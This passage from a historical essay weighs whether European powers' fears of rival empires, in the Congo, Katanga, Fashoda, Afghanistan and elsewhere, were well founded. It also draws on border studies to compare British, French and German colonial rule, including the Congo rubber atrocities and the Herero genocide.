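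France also had a forestalling motive. French officials seem to have feared that Leopold would run out of money and sell to Britain. Ferry, then prime minister, also saw an advantage in Leopold's promise of free trade. A state that could not tax imports would have no revenue, which made it more likely that France could one day buy it.

Bismarck recognised the association in November 1884, just before the Berlin Conference opened, and accepted very large borders for it. He wanted the territory to go to a powerless king who promised free trade rather than to France or Portugal, and he was courting France at the time. Britain recognised the association on 16 December, although the Foreign Office was divided. By the time the conference closed, every state taking part except Turkey had recognised it.

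Britain's fear of a French rival was well founded. France had ratified its treaties and had men on the ground, though they had founded only three posts in the disputed Kwilu-Niari valley and a few on the Congo. France's fear of Britain had less basis, because the British government had just tried to give the river mouth to Portugal and showed little interest in ruling the Congo itself.

The comparison premise was true, at best, for merchants. Each government asked whether Leopold would be better for trade than its rival, and judging by his promises, he was. The evidence that he would be good for the Congolese was mainly his own publicity. There was also evidence against this. As early as 1860 he had told the Belgian government that the country needed a colony, and his favourite example was the Dutch East Indies, which had been very profitable for the Netherlands. His regime became notorious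 for forced labour and violence. The free trade that made him acceptable may have made this worse, because the conference banned import duties for at least twenty years and he had to raise money from the Congo in some other way.

Foeken suggests that the powers' biggest mistake was to expect Leopold to fail. Britain and Germany supported him to keep France out, and France accepted him because it hoped to take over from him.

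Governments may have had an alternative to recognising a king's private association as a state. The conference's final treaty provided for an international commission to oversee navigation on the Congo and to supervise free trade wherever no power was sovereign. Governments could have tried to build on this provision, but they never set the commission up. Its purpose would have been to protect traders, so Africans might not have done well under it, but it would at least have made it harder for one man to treat the country as his own.

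### What the Berlin Conference changed

Most African borders came out of later agreements between pairs of governments, although people often describe the Berlin Conference as the meeting where Europeans divided Africa. Fourteen states took part in the conference, none of them African, and their formal business was mostly trade and shipping. Ferry had asked to keep territory off the agenda because France expected to do better in separate talks with Portugal and Leopold. Those talks, held behind the scenes, settled borders around the Congo and were difficult enough to delay the final session by three months.

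The conference did make a rule about claims, usually called "effective occupation", in Articles 34 and 35 of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*. Article 34 required a power that took new land on the African coast, or declared a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could "make good any claims of their own". Article 35 required powers to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where agreed, freedom of trade and transit. Article 35 did not mention protectorates, which suited Britain because it did not want to pay to govern every place it protected.

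Neither article applied inland. By February 1885 there was not much unclaimed coast left either, so in strict law the rule covered very little.

The conference therefore probably didn't start the rush. Bismarck took four stretches of coast in about ten months, and some of his annexations, including Cameroon, came before the delegates met. Foeken finds that the partition almost stopped after 1885 and picked up again about five years later, when Britain and Germany were competing over Uganda. If the new rule had caused a rush, it would probably have come sooner.

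Other historians give the conference more weight, because it set out what governments had to do to get a claim recognised, and because expeditions went into Central Africa afterwards to collect treaties, by force if necessary. Both views can be right, since the Act put no legal duty on anyone to occupy the interior, but men there often behaved as if it did.

### Katanga, 1891

Katanga, in the south-east of the Congo basin, is an example. The maps of 1885 showed it as Leopold's, but he had nobody there and no treaty with its ruler, Msiri, who had built his kingdom by trading in ivory, copper and slaves. Reports of gold and copper attracted Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate whose British South Africa Company held a royal charter. If Rhodes's agents got a treaty and raised a flag, Leopold might lose his claim.

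The company sent Alfred Sharpe and Joseph Thomson to get Msiri to sign. Sharpe reached Msiri's capital, Bunkeya, in 1890 but failed to persuade him. Thomson set out from the south and never got there. Sharpe was not worried, because Msiri was about sixty and Sharpe thought Katanga would fall to the company when he died.

Leopold sent several expeditions of his own. William Stairs, a Canadian-born officer in the British army, led the decisive one, which left Zanzibar in June 1891 with about 400 African porters and soldiers. Stairs had orders to take Katanga whether or not Msiri agreed. If a company expedition arrived after he had a treaty, he was to make it leave, by force if necessary.

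Near Bunkeya, local people told the expedition that three Europeans were already in the town. Stairs's party at first thought Thomson had beaten them, but the three turned out to be missionaries. Talks began on 17 December, and Msiri stalled, hoping to set the two sides against each other. Stairs feared that Thomson might appear at any moment and that Msiri's main army would return from the south. On 19 December he gave Msiri an ultimatum. The next day one of Stairs's officers, Omer Bodson, went to arrest the king and shot him dead. Bodson was fatally wounded, and the expedition's soldiers then massacred people in the village. Stairs then backed Msiri's adopted son as chief of a smaller territory under Leopold's flag.

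The fear had a sound basis in 1890, when the company had two men trying to reach Bunkeya, but in December 1891 Thomson was nowhere near it. Msiri didn't want a treaty, so a few more weeks of negotiation might not have produced one, but the imagined race gave Stairs a reason not to try. It is also unclear what Katanga's people gained by coming under Leopold's rule rather than Rhodes's.

### Fashoda, 1898

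Britain had accepted Leopold to keep France out of the Congo, but by the late 1890s he was a nuisance to Britain on the Nile. In 1896 he sent a column of 5,000 Congolese soldiers towards the river. They mutinied the following year, and their surviving Belgian officers fled.

A much smaller French force got further. Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand landed in Gabon in June 1896 with orders to make the country around Fashoda, a ruined Egyptian fort on the White Nile, a French protectorate. Expeditions from Ethiopia were supposed to join him but did not arrive. He reached Fashoda on 10 July 1898 with a force of 132. On 19 September Kitchener, who had just defeated the Mahdists at Omdurman, came up the river to meet him with gunboats and 1,500 men.

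The two commanders were polite to each other and drank whisky together, but their governments came close to war. The British government demanded an unconditional withdrawal and mobilised its naval reserves. The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, remarked that the British had soldiers and "we only have arguments", and on 3 November his government told Marchand to leave. A few months later the two countries agreed to divide their spheres along the line between the Nile and Congo basins.

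For the first time, a British warning about the upper Nile corresponded to an actual French column with written orders. Whether its 132 soldiers could have harmed Egypt is a separate question. Some French enthusiasts alarmed British officials by talking of a Nile dam, which was as impractical as the one in Bentley's handbook. The historian Alexander Kanya-Forstner, whose work Foeken summarises, thinks the real aim was to pressure Britain into an international conference about Egypt. The plan relied on help from Germany, Russia and Ethiopia and on Britain responding with diplomacy. Kanya-Forstner calls both expectations illusions.

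So the French were coming largely because the British were already in Egypt. Marchand's journey also shows that arriving first could matter little, since he arrived ten weeks before Kitchener and France gained nothing from it.

### Scoring the rival premise

The table covers only whether the rival would have taken the territory, and leaves aside whether it would have been worse.

| Case | Who feared whom | Was the rival coming? | Main evidence |
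|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, 1881 | France feared Italy | Unproven | Italy had settlers and a state-backed railway there, but Foeken reports no colonial aspirations |
| Bechuanaland, 1883–85 | Britain feared a link between Germany and the Boers | Boers yes, German link doubtful | Two Boer republics stood on Tswana land; German claims were on the Atlantic coast |
| Cameroon, 1884 | German traders and British officials feared each other | Yes, on both sides | The treaty of 12 July, Moore's plea the day before, and Hewett's arrival about a week later |
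| Congo, 1884–85 | Britain feared France, and France feared Britain | France yes, Britain doubtful | France had ratified Brazza's treaties; Britain had tried to give the river mouth to Portugal |
| Katanga, 1891 | Leopold feared Rhodes's company | Yes in 1890, but not close by in December 1891 | Sharpe's and Thomson's missions; the only other Europeans in Bunkeya were missionaries |
| Fashoda, 1898 | Britain feared France | Yes | Marchand's orders and his force at the fort |

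On this scoring, a rival was clearly on its way in four of the six cases and partly in a fifth. This doesn't show how often such warnings were true across Africa, because the six cases are not a random sample. They are famous, several of them because two powers raced for the same place. A random sample would also include cases where a government annexed a territory after warning of a rival that never set out, and histories rarely cover those cases at length.

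## Was Russia coming for India?

Foreign scholars have been able to read the tsarist archives since 1991. They have found no plan to conquer India that any Russian government adopted in the later nineteenth century. Russia did plan to frighten Britain by marching towards India, and began to carry out that plan in 1878. Historians have also learned a good deal about why Russian armies kept moving south. Between 1845 and 1895 Russia added about 1.5 million square miles of Central Asia to its empire, according to Morrison's *Re-writing the Russian Conquest of Central Asia*. The advance that worried British officials in India was real, but they had to guess where it would stop.

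### The forward school and its critics

British officials disagreed about how to respond. The forward school, whose leading writer was Sir Henry Rawlinson, wanted to push British outposts beyond the frontier, place agents in Central Asia and make buffer states of Persia and Afghanistan. Its opponents followed Sir John Lawrence, viceroy of India in the 1860s, and wanted to keep to the existing frontier. They thought an advance would cost more than India could afford and make enemies of the Afghans, and that Britain would do more good by spending the money on governing India well. People called this policy "masterly inactivity", a term its critics used disparagingly.

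Despite their quarrel, the two schools had much in common. Yapp (2001), in *The Legend of the Great Game*, finds that few people in either expected a Russian invasion. Both schools feared that Indians would rebel if a Russian army came close, and that Britain would then need so many soldiers to hold India that it would no longer be worth holding. Writers on both sides compared India to a powder magazine or a volcano. Both schools also wanted an agreement with Russia, though neither trusted Russia to keep one if circumstances changed.

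So the two sides mostly disagreed about what moving first would do. Rawlinson's side believed it would keep Russia at a distance, while Lawrence's side believed it would use up the troops and goodwill on which British rule depended. Britain tried the forward policy in Afghanistan twice.

### The first Afghan war

In 1839 a British army marched into Afghanistan and replaced its ruler, Dost Muhammad, with a former king, Shah Shuja. A Russian envoy named Vitkevich had recently visited Kabul, and British officials feared that the country was drifting towards Russia. In the same year Russia sent an expedition against Khiva, a khanate south of the Aral Sea. Morrison argues in *Twin Imperial Disasters* that the two invasions were linked, because each government was reacting to intelligence about the other. Officials on both sides had similar fears and "sense of entitlement".

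The British invasion can't have given Russia the idea of attacking Khiva, though. The Russian commander, General Perovskii, needed more than 10,000 camels, and the Russians began collecting them 18 months before he set out. They therefore started in 1838 at the latest, before British troops entered Afghanistan. News of the invasion may have made the Russians more determined to go.

Perovskii's winter march failed in the steppe before he reached Khiva, which is about 500 miles north of Herat, the main city of western Afghanistan. A Russian army that couldn't reach Khiva was in no position to threaten India.

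Meanwhile, British ambitions had grown. By 1840 Sir William Macnaghten, the British envoy in Kabul, was proposing to annex Herat and coerce the Sikhs, who ruled the Punjab. He also planned to send agents, and perhaps soldiers, into Turkestan, the settled country north of Afghanistan. "We have a beautiful game on our hands," he wrote. Afghans killed him in 1841 and destroyed the Kabul garrison as it retreated in January 1842. Britain soon left Afghanistan, and Dost Muhammad returned to his throne.

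Britain then annexed Sind in 1843 and the Punjab in 1849, which brought its frontier up to the Afghan mountains. Fear of Russia does not explain much of this. Macnaghten had included the Punjab in his grand scheme, but he was dead, and the disaster at Kabul had turned opinion against adventures in Central Asia. According to Yapp, no one in British India felt much urgency about Russia again until the 1860s. In 1849 Russia's forward post on the western steppe was a fort near the Aral Sea, about a thousand miles from Peshawar. The two annexations look more like a continuation of Britain's effort to dominate the Indian states, which had been under way since Lord Wellesley's time at the start of the century, when its main opponents were Indian rulers.

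### Why Russia kept advancing

In 1801 Tsar Paul I, whose sanity was in doubt, sent 20,000 Cossacks to invade India. They had only got as far as the Volga, near Saratov, when they were told to stop. Morrison (2014), in *Killing the 'Cotton Canard' and getting rid of the 'Great Game'*, calls this the only authorised Russian attempt to invade India. He finds that the soldiers and ministers who later planned the conquest of Central Asia seldom thought about British India.

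Russian planners were concerned with forts and food. In 1847 Russia built a fort near the Aral Sea, and in 1853 it captured another, Aq Masjid, from the khanate of Khoqand. It then tried to create a stable frontier with a line of forts along the Syr Darya river, in some of the most barren country on the steppe. By the early 1860s the only way to secure such a frontier seemed to be to conquer the fertile land around Tashkent, which Russian troops took in 1865.

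Russian leaders also thought about prestige. They believed that any sign of weakness would invite attack from their Asian neighbours and contempt from their European rivals. They attacked Khiva again in 1873 partly to make up for Perovskii's failure and for a massacre of Russian troops in 1717. Britain mattered to them as the leading great power, whose reach they wanted to match. Morrison calls the conquest "a game of insecurities and competitive emulation".

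He rejects two other explanations. Soviet historians blamed Moscow's textile manufacturers, who supposedly wanted a new source of cotton when the American Civil War cut off their supply. But the conquest was under way by 1853, eight years before that war began. Other writers have blamed generals who disobeyed orders. But until Tashkent fell, every expedition needed the tsar's personal approval and months of preparation, if only to gather enough camels. Local officers had more freedom after that, because they were fighting in farming country where they could feed their men.

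Morrison thinks the advance might have ended at Tashkent. The Russian government had no plans to go further and hoped to make the city the centre of a puppet khanate. If that had worked, Khoqand, Khiva and Bukhara might have survived as buffer states, much as Afghanistan did. But war with Bukhara broke out in 1866 and ended the plan.

In November 1864, the Russian foreign minister, Prince Alexander Gorchakov, sent his embassies a circular explaining Russia's advance into Central Asia to foreign governments. He wrote that a civilised state bordering on nomads has to subdue them to stop their raids, and then has to subdue the peoples further off who raid its new subjects. He said that the United States, France in Algeria and Britain in India had all done the same, and that "the greatest difficulty consists in knowing how to stop".

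Like the civilising mission, this plea of necessity doesn't depend on a rival. Its weakness is that every advance creates a new border with new neighbours, so the same reasoning would justify the next advance, and it gives no test for when a government is safe. In late 1878, when the British were saying that they did not mean to annex Afghanistan, a Russian diplomat wrote that their history in India, like Russia's in Turkestan, proved that "one does not stop when one wishes".

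India did come up in private. In 1863 the war minister, Dmitrii Miliutin, wanted to join up two lines of forts, and he used the prospect of threatening India to win over the more cautious foreign minister, Gorchakov. Morrison treats this as the kind of thing officials said to win arguments in St Petersburg. That seems right about Miliutin, who had military reasons for joining the forts. But if the argument worked on Gorchakov, the chance to put pressure on Britain was at least part of why the government as a whole agreed.

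### The march of 1878

By early 1878 Russia had defeated the Ottoman Empire, and the peace treaty that March gave it new territory and a large client state in Bulgaria. Britain was determined to undo much of this, and its prime minister, Disraeli, summoned Indian troops to Malta to show that he could use India's army against Russia. Morrison's *Beyond the 'Great Game'* (2017), which draws on Russian, Uzbek, British and Indian archives, gives the most detailed account of how Russia responded.

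On 2 April the governor-general of Turkestan, K. P. von Kaufman, suggested by telegram that Russia threaten British interests in Asia by moving troops towards Afghanistan. Two weeks later Miliutin called a meeting to discuss a bolder scheme, Baron Tornau's plan to force Persia into an alliance and march through Herat to India. The governor of Orenburg said that this would take at least 150,000 men and that nobody could transport their supplies. Miliutin, who called the project "fantastical" in his diary, got the meeting to agree to a smaller plan, in which columns from Turkestan and the Caspian would march towards the Afghan frontier to make the British fear for India.

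Miliutin also wanted to "forestall any thoughts the English government might have" about Central Asia, a version of the argument British officials used about him. Almost as an afterthought, he proposed sending someone to Kabul to assure the amir, Shir Ali, that the troops were not directed against him.

By 18 July von Kaufman had 12,356 men waiting in and around Samarkand, many of them near a village called Jam. In a popular history, Peter Hopkirk described a force of 30,000 that was going to invade India. Von Kaufman's troops never reached the Afghan border. The European powers had settled the Balkan dispute at a congress in Berlin that month, and on 30 July von Kaufman learned that the tsar had cancelled the march. Some of the men died of disease in the camps, and one Russian newspaper correspondent claimed that they had buried at least two a day.

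The envoy, General Stoletov, carried on and rode into Kabul on 10 August, eleven days after von Kaufman received the order to stand down. The amir, Shir Ali, had not wanted him to come. A British informant in Kabul reported in June that the amir had written to Tashkent to say he could not receive a Russian envoy. The amir had said privately that he might lose his kingdom if he allied with Russia, and that his fate would be sealed if he gave in to the British.

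The viceroy, Lord Lytton, had wanted a permanent British mission in Kabul since 1876, but Shir Ali had kept putting him off. Lytton did not expect Russia to invade. He had written that "a wild Russian invasion of India is not the danger we foresee", and he guessed correctly that the troops at Jam were there for "frightening, rather than for fighting". But he seems to have been both alarmed and delighted at the thought of a Russian envoy in Kabul. On 3 August, acting on a premature report that the Russians had arrived, he wrote to London that their action "fortunately affords us a convenient opportunity" to send a British mission. In the same letter he asked what he should do if the amir allied with Russia.

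Afghan guards turned the British mission back at the Khyber Pass in September, and in November Britain invaded. The invasion horrified the Russians, whose planners had assumed that Britain would not dare to attack Afghanistan for fear that Indian Muslims would revolt. They had relied on a memorandum by General Geins, who thought that the British position in India was hopeless. The Russians now urged Shir Ali to come to terms with Britain and refused him troops. When he fled north and asked to see the tsar, Gorchakov replied that a visit would be useless. Shir Ali died in Afghanistan early in 1879.

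Some historians doubt that the Russians blundered into this. Morgan (1981), in *Anglo Russian Rivalry in Central Asia 1810 1895*, credited von Kaufman with "skilful finessing", as Morrison notes. The Russian historian Evgeny Sergeev, who has also used the archives, argues that the march was carefully planned and aimed at northern Afghanistan and, eventually, at destabilising British India. Morrison has the better case. If St Petersburg had meant to lure Britain into a war, it would hardly have told the amir to back down, and the dismay in its internal telegrams was real.

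The best evidence for Lytton is that von Kaufman asked that September for a Russian protectorate over Afghanistan, and in November for a permanent garrison there to threaten India. Miliutin turned him down. But by then Russia's military agent in London had warned that Britain was ready to go to war over Afghanistan, so British firmness may have helped to keep Russia out. British firmness had nothing to do with the decision to recall the troops from Jam, which came before Lytton had done anything.

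### What Britain got from the second war

The British set up their mission in Kabul under Louis Cavagnari. In September 1879 a crowd killed him and his escort, and the following July an Afghan army defeated a British force at Maiwand. By 1880 British officials badly wanted to leave and needed someone to hand the country to. They settled on Abd al-Rahman, a nephew of Shir Ali, who had spent a decade in Samarkand on a Russian pension.

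Russia had not sent Abdur Rahman, though Lepel Griffin, who negotiated with him for the British, was sure it had. Von Kaufman ignored his preparations to leave but gave him no money or weapons. The British had gone to war to keep Russian influence out of Kabul, yet they ended the war by giving the throne to a man they believed was under Russian influence.

He took British subsidies and arms but ignored British wishes, and he was no friendlier to Russia. In 1883 he told a visitor in Russian service that the Russians were the Afghans' enemies, because there would have been no war if Shir Ali had not trusted Stoletov. Britain claimed a protectorate over Afghanistan but had almost no control over him.

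The war also affected what Russia did next. Russia's failure to help Shir Ali was humiliating, and early in 1879 two senior officers urged the government to restore its prestige by advancing into Transcaspia, the desert east of the Caspian Sea, and annexing the oasis of Merv. An expedition began within months, and Russia took Merv in 1884. The next year its troops attacked an Afghan force at Panjdeh, to the south, and Britain prepared for war before agreeing with Russia to negotiate a border.

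Lytton's war helped bring a Russian army to the Afghan frontier at Panjdeh, even though the army's arrival looks like just what the forward school had warned about. The war was not the only cause, because the Russian plans to campaign in Transcaspia, which Lytton had seen described in intercepted letters in 1876, were genuine. Russia might have come anyway, though perhaps later.

### Legend and sincere fear

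Yapp found that the phrase "Great Game", which makes all this sound like one long contest, originally meant something else. Captain Arthur Conolly, a British political agent, used it in 1840 about the chance to improve life in Afghanistan, and in another passage he wanted Britain to "help Russia cordially to all that she has a right to expect". The earliest use Yapp found for Anglo-Russian rivalry in Central Asia is in an 1879 book by Demetrius Boulger, who wanted a forward policy. It became common only after the Second World War.

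British and Russian troops fought each other in Central Asia only once, at Dushakh in August 1918, in what Yapp calls a scuffle. *Two Forgotten Missions in Central Asia*, published in History Today, quotes Lord Palmerston's 1835 description of the two countries as "snarling at each other, hating each other but neither wishing for war". Secret agents achieved little. After the emir of Bukhara executed two British representatives in 1842, Britain discouraged its officers from travelling in Turkestan, and it got most of its useful information from Russian newspapers and the Russian Geographical Society. As a result, it missed how short of money Russia was and how worried Russia was about its European border. Yapp argues that Russia threatened India because it was weak and could not spare troops from Europe.

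Information was poor, which allowed a lot of guesswork. In 1884 Sir Charles MacGregor, a senior officer in India, calculated that holding the country would take 55,000 British soldiers with the frontier as it was, 70,000 if Russia took Herat, and 125,000 if Russian influence reached the Indian border. This seemed to be a reason to stop Russia as far away as possible. But MacGregor also estimated that, after setting aside enough men to keep order in India, Britain would have only about 40,000 troops, mostly Indian, free to fight an invader. Yapp thinks the debate over defending India, which ran for another twenty years or so, had little substance and continued partly because it suited the people taking part.

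British officials remembered the great rebellion of 1857 and really did fear another, so it is too strong to call the defence of India a pretext for expansion, as some historians have. The officials were also right that Russia wanted to stir up unrest in India. Yapp finds that every Russian march on India under discussion was meant to do this and to tie down British troops, so that Britain would be less able to oppose Russia in Europe. The Russians had learned some of this from the British. Geins said that he was relying on "the authority of the English themselves", whose officers had been publishing their worries for years.

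The rebellion never came, and news of Russian troop movements in 1878 caused no unrest in India. If the real danger was a rebellion in India, it made little sense to send thousands of soldiers out of the country to fight the Afghans, so Lawrence's followers could fully share the fear of a rebellion and still oppose the war.

### The case for taking Afghanistan

The rival premise is false for India. It is true for the khanates, which Russia did take, but Britain had almost no influence there and was not competing to rule them. For Afghanistan it is doubtful. Russia won a hearing in Kabul for a few months in 1878, after Britain had challenged it in the Balkans, and then refused to establish a protectorate when its own governor-general asked for one. A British official could not have known about that refusal, but he knew that Russia had absorbed or subdued three khanates in about ten years,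 and he could reasonably wonder whether Afghanistan would be next.

A Russian client in Kabul would have been worse for the British in India than an independent amir, but that gave Afghans little reason to accept a British client. They fought both powers' influence when they could. Shir Ali thought that an alliance with either power might cost him his throne.

Moving first failed in both Afghan wars. Britain lost an army in the first, and the steppe, rather than the British invasion, stopped the Russians. The second helped to set off the Russian advance on Merv. Britain may have succeeded in discouraging a Russian protectorate in the autumn of 1878, but probably because it was ready to fight Russia, and it could have threatened that without occupying Kabul.

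The necessity premise is the weakest of the four. Lytton thought it impossible to preserve "an independent barbarous State between two great civilized powers", yet Afghanistan became roughly that under Abd al-Rahman and stayed that way. Britain and Russia had been working towards such a settlement since 1867. They agreed to treat Afghanistan as a neutral zone under British influence, then marked out its northern border, and in 1907 settled their remaining differences over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. Britain had sent an army into Tibet only a few years earlier for fear of Russian influence. Russia did negotiate, though forward-school officials could say that it signed because Britain had shown it would fight.

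## Would the rival empire have ruled worse?

Supporters of each empire said it treated its subjects better than the others did. In 1918 the British government published a Blue Book on German atrocities in South West Africa, which helped the case against returning Germany's colonies after the war. Germany replied in 1919 with a White Book about British atrocities. French writers contrasted British aloofness with France's readiness to turn Africans into Frenchmen. In Russia, Prince Esper Ukhtomsky, who had toured Asia with the future Nicholas II, held that Russians had a kinship with Asian peoples that the British lacked.

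These writers could not all have been right if they meant the same thing by better rule. Each might have been right about something, such as schools or taxes, but most would have praised their own empire whatever it did, so their praise is little help in ranking the empires. Governments could publicize even accurate criticism of a rival only while it was convenient. The Blue Book's evidence against the Germans was largely sound, and much of it was sworn African testimony. Yet in 1926, when South Africa governed the territory and white politicians there wanted to get on with the German settlers, the local legislature voted to have copies destroyed.

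### Rubber in Leopold's Congo

Leopold had won recognition for his state by promising free trade, but holding the Congo was expensive. In 1891 and 1892 he declared that all its land and raw materials belonged to the state. The new pneumatic tyre was raising demand for rubber, so in 1892 he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect it in two river basins in the north. He was the majority shareholder in both.

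*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero 2021) describes how the companies forced villagers to collect rubber. Company agents counted the men in each village and set them a quota, usually about 4 kg of dried rubber every two weeks. Around Baringa this kept men in the forest for about ten days out of every fourteen, and the fields went untended. The companies recruited armed sentries from other regions so that they would be readier to use violence. The sentries took families hostage and flogged or killed men who fell short. Soldiers had to produce a human hand for every bullet they fired, to show that they had not wasted it. Village chiefs who did not enforce the quotas faced prison or death. In July 1902 the company held 44 chiefs from the villages around a single post.

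By one estimate, 10 million people, about half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920. The figure is very rough because nobody had counted the population beforehand, and it includes many deaths from disease and deaths from the years after Leopold's rule.

The companies left in 1906, when the rubber was nearly exhausted, and Belgium took the colony over in 1908. Lowes and Montero tested whether those 14 years had lasting effects by comparing villages just inside the concessions with villages just outside. The companies might have chosen places that were already different from the rest of the country, but villages on either side of a boundary were probably much alike, because officials had drawn the boundaries along the edges of river basins when Europeans knew little about the interior. The available data on rainfall, soil, population density and the slave trade show no jump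 at the boundary.

The study therefore compared people living within 100 km of the boundary, using household surveys from 2007 and 2014. Those just inside had about 26% less wealth and about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, in an area where the average was five. Women and children were also shorter for their age. One reason may be that the companies damaged local government. Interviews with 520 people in the town of Gemena showed that village chiefs in the old concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and did less to maintain roads and schools.

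Leopold ruled both sides of this boundary, so the gap measures the effect of the companies. The total harm was larger if people outside their territory suffered too. The study can't show whether France, the rival that Britain feared in 1884, would have treated the Congolese better. The French Congo, across the river, offers some evidence. In 1899 France divided most of it among about 40 concession companies, and reports of hostage-taking and killings followed. In 1905 the French government sent Brazza, who had claimed the country for France, to investigate. He died on the way home, and the government suppressed his mission's report.

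France might still have ruled the whole basin more mildly, because it was copying a system that Leopold had already shown to be profitable. But Lowes and Montero note that every major colonial power granted such concessions, and Britain handed all of Rhodesia to Rhodes's company. Leopold's rule was probably worse for the Congolese than either government's would have been, though how much worse is uncertain.

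### Neighbours under Britain and France

In 2000, primary schools in former British colonies in Africa enrolled about 70% of school-age children, well above the share in former French colonies. This doesn't prove that Britain ruled better, because Britain tended to take places with more trade, where demand for schooling was already higher, and much of the West African coast, where missionaries found it easiest to work. Salisbury joked in the Lords that the large tracts France received in 1890 were "light land".

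Economists try to get round this by comparing people on either side of a border that Europeans drew through a single region. Britain and France created two such borders when they divided Germany's colonies of Togoland and Cameroon during and after the First World War.

*Borders That Divide* (Cogneau and Moradi, 2014) compares the British and French parts of Togoland, a former German colony, using the enlistment papers of men who joined Britain's colonial army in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, between 1908 and 1955. It counts a recruit as literate if he could sign his name. Among men born near the new border before 1914, who could have started school under the Germans, literacy was about the same on both sides. Among those born later in the south, the British side moved ahead by 24 percentage points. In the north, where both powers restricted missionaries, no gap appeared. Recruits from the two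 sides did not differ in height, which suggests that children ate about equally well under both powers.

Cogneau and Moradi attribute part of the gap to policy on mission schools. Britain subsidised the schools and let them teach in local languages, while France required them to teach in French and follow the official curriculum. Between 1925 and 1938, nearly three-quarters of the authorised mission schools in French Togo lost their authorisation. Men who crossed a border to join a British army may not have been typical of French Togo, but surveys from 1998 show a literacy gap of similar size.

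The same study has a little evidence on Germany. Before the war, school enrolment in German Togoland was roughly level with that in the British Gold Coast, so by this measure, at least, Germany did not rule worse than Britain.

*Comparing British and French Colonial Legacies* (Lee and Schultz, 2012) found that in Cameroon, rural households on the formerly British side were richer and had better access to piped water. It found no such difference in towns or in services provided by the central government. Lee and Schultz suggest that Britain left stronger local institutions because it governed through local leaders and did not use forced labour. The French authorities demanded ten days' labour a year and conscripted men to build a railway in harsh conditions. Many people from the French side went to work for wages on plantations in the British part.

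Selective migration may explain the wealth gap. Dupraz (2017), in *French and British Colonial Legacies in Education*, used census data that record where people were born as well as where they live. He found no difference in wealth between household heads born on the two sides of the border, and concluded that the gap comes from selective migration away from it. He measured wealth only by an index of housing quality, but knowing people's birthplaces is a real advantage. Migration is a less obvious explanation for the difference in piped water.

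Dupraz also found that the side with more schooling changed over time. Boys who reached school age in the 1920s and 1930s were about 10 percentage points more likely to attend school if they were born on the British side. After France began spending more, boys of the 1950s were 4 points more likely to finish primary school if they were born on the French side. People born in the 1970s were 9 points more likely to finish high school if they came from the formerly British part. Dupraz puts this down to the French practice of making weak pupils repeat a year, after which many drop out.

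The two empires rank differently on other measures, so an advocate of either could choose a measure and a decade that favour it. *The Interplay Between Colonial History and Postcolonial Institutions* (Mabeu and Pongou, 2021) finds that people on the formerly British side are less likely to have jobs outside farming, and that infant mortality is about the same on both sides. *Colonial origins and quality of education* (Bekkouche and Dupraz) reports that pupils in Cameroon's French-style schools do better in mathematics.

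Border studies are much better evidence than national averages, but they have limits. They pick up the effects of policy after independence as well as those of colonial rule. *Development at the border* (Cogneau, Mesplé-Somps and Spielvogel, 2013) attributes large gaps in consumption at the border between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire in the late 1980s to different policies on cocoa and coffee, and finds that the gaps disappeared in the 1990s when the policies converged. Togo and Cameroon were also unusual colonies, because Britain and France held them under League of Nations mandates that in theory restricted forced labour. And people near a border could leave if one ruler became intolerable, which may have restrained both powers.

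### Extermination, camps and detention

Surveys leave out the people an empire killed. Judged by deaths, the clearest case of a worse ruler, apart from Leopold, is Germany in South West Africa. The Herero rebelled in January 1904. That August General Lothar von Trotha defeated them at the Waterberg and drove them into the Omaheke desert, where his troops cut them off from water. In October he announced that every Herero man found in German territory would be shot, armed or not, and that women and children would be driven out or fired on. Berlin cancelled the order in December, but the Germans put survivors in camps, where thousands died of hunger, disease and forced labour. The Nama, who rebelled later in 1904, suffered the same treatment. By common estimates, up to 80% of the Herero and half of the Nama were dead by 1908. In 2021 the German government acknowledged that this was genocide.

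Britain had used camps a few years earlier, in the South African War of 1899–1902. Its army burned Boer farms and put the families, and Black Africans from the same districts, into separate camps. About 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died there, mainly of disease, in conditions that Britain had created and was slow to improve. Emily Hobhouse, a British campaigner, caused a scandal by reporting what she had seen, and death rates in the Boer camps fell after the government acted. This was terrible, but the British government was not trying to exterminate the people in the camps, as von Trotha was with the Herero.

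In East Africa, where Britain had competed with Germany, German rule was also deadlier at first. German troops put down the Maji Maji rebellion of 1905–07 in the south of what is now Tanzania by destroying crops, and the resulting famine brought the death toll to between 75,000 and 300,000. Britain's worst violence in Kenya came in the 1950s, during the Mau Mau uprising, which was largely about land that settlers had taken. The colonial government hanged more than 1,000 people, detained tens of thousands without trial and tortured many of them. In 2013 Britain expressed regret and agreed to pay £19.9 million to about 5,200 survivors.

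British rule also differed from one people to the next. In Uganda in the 1890s, Britain allied with Buganda to fight a devastating war against the neighbouring kingdom of Bunyoro, then gave Buganda some of Bunyoro's land. A Ganda chief could sincerely have said he was better off under Britain than he would have been under Germany, but that would have meant little to someone from Bunyoro.

The premise that a rival would rule worse was probably true for the Herero, but Britain did not act on it. Herero leaders agreed to British protection in 1876, but London annexed only the harbour at Walvis Bay and later let Germany have the rest. In 1904 more than a thousand Herero escaped from the desert into British Bechuanaland. Nobody in 1884 could have known what von Trotha would do, and rule by Britain or one of its dominions did not guarantee safety. In 1922 South Africa, which by then governed the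 territory, sent aircraft to bomb the Bondelswarts, a Nama people who were resisting a tax on dogs, and its forces killed about 100 of them.

### What did the ruled prefer?

In September 1895 three Tswana rulers, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, arrived in England to stop the government from handing their countries to Rhodes's company. They had been under British protection since 1885. Since then, they had watched the company conquer the Ndebele, their neighbours to the north-east, and take Ndebele land. They feared that they would lose their own land too, and that the company's traders would sell large amounts of liquor there.

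Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, told them to come to terms with the company, then went on holiday. The three men spent the next weeks touring British towns with the help of missionaries, speaking to church and temperance audiences, who petitioned Chamberlain on their behalf. In November he agreed that they could stay under the Crown. In exchange they accepted a tax and gave up a strip of land for Rhodes's railway. Weeks later Leander Starr Jameson, one of Rhodes's lieutenants, led company police from the edge of the protectorate on a failed raid into the Transvaal. The scandal ended the company's chances of getting the rest of the protectorate.

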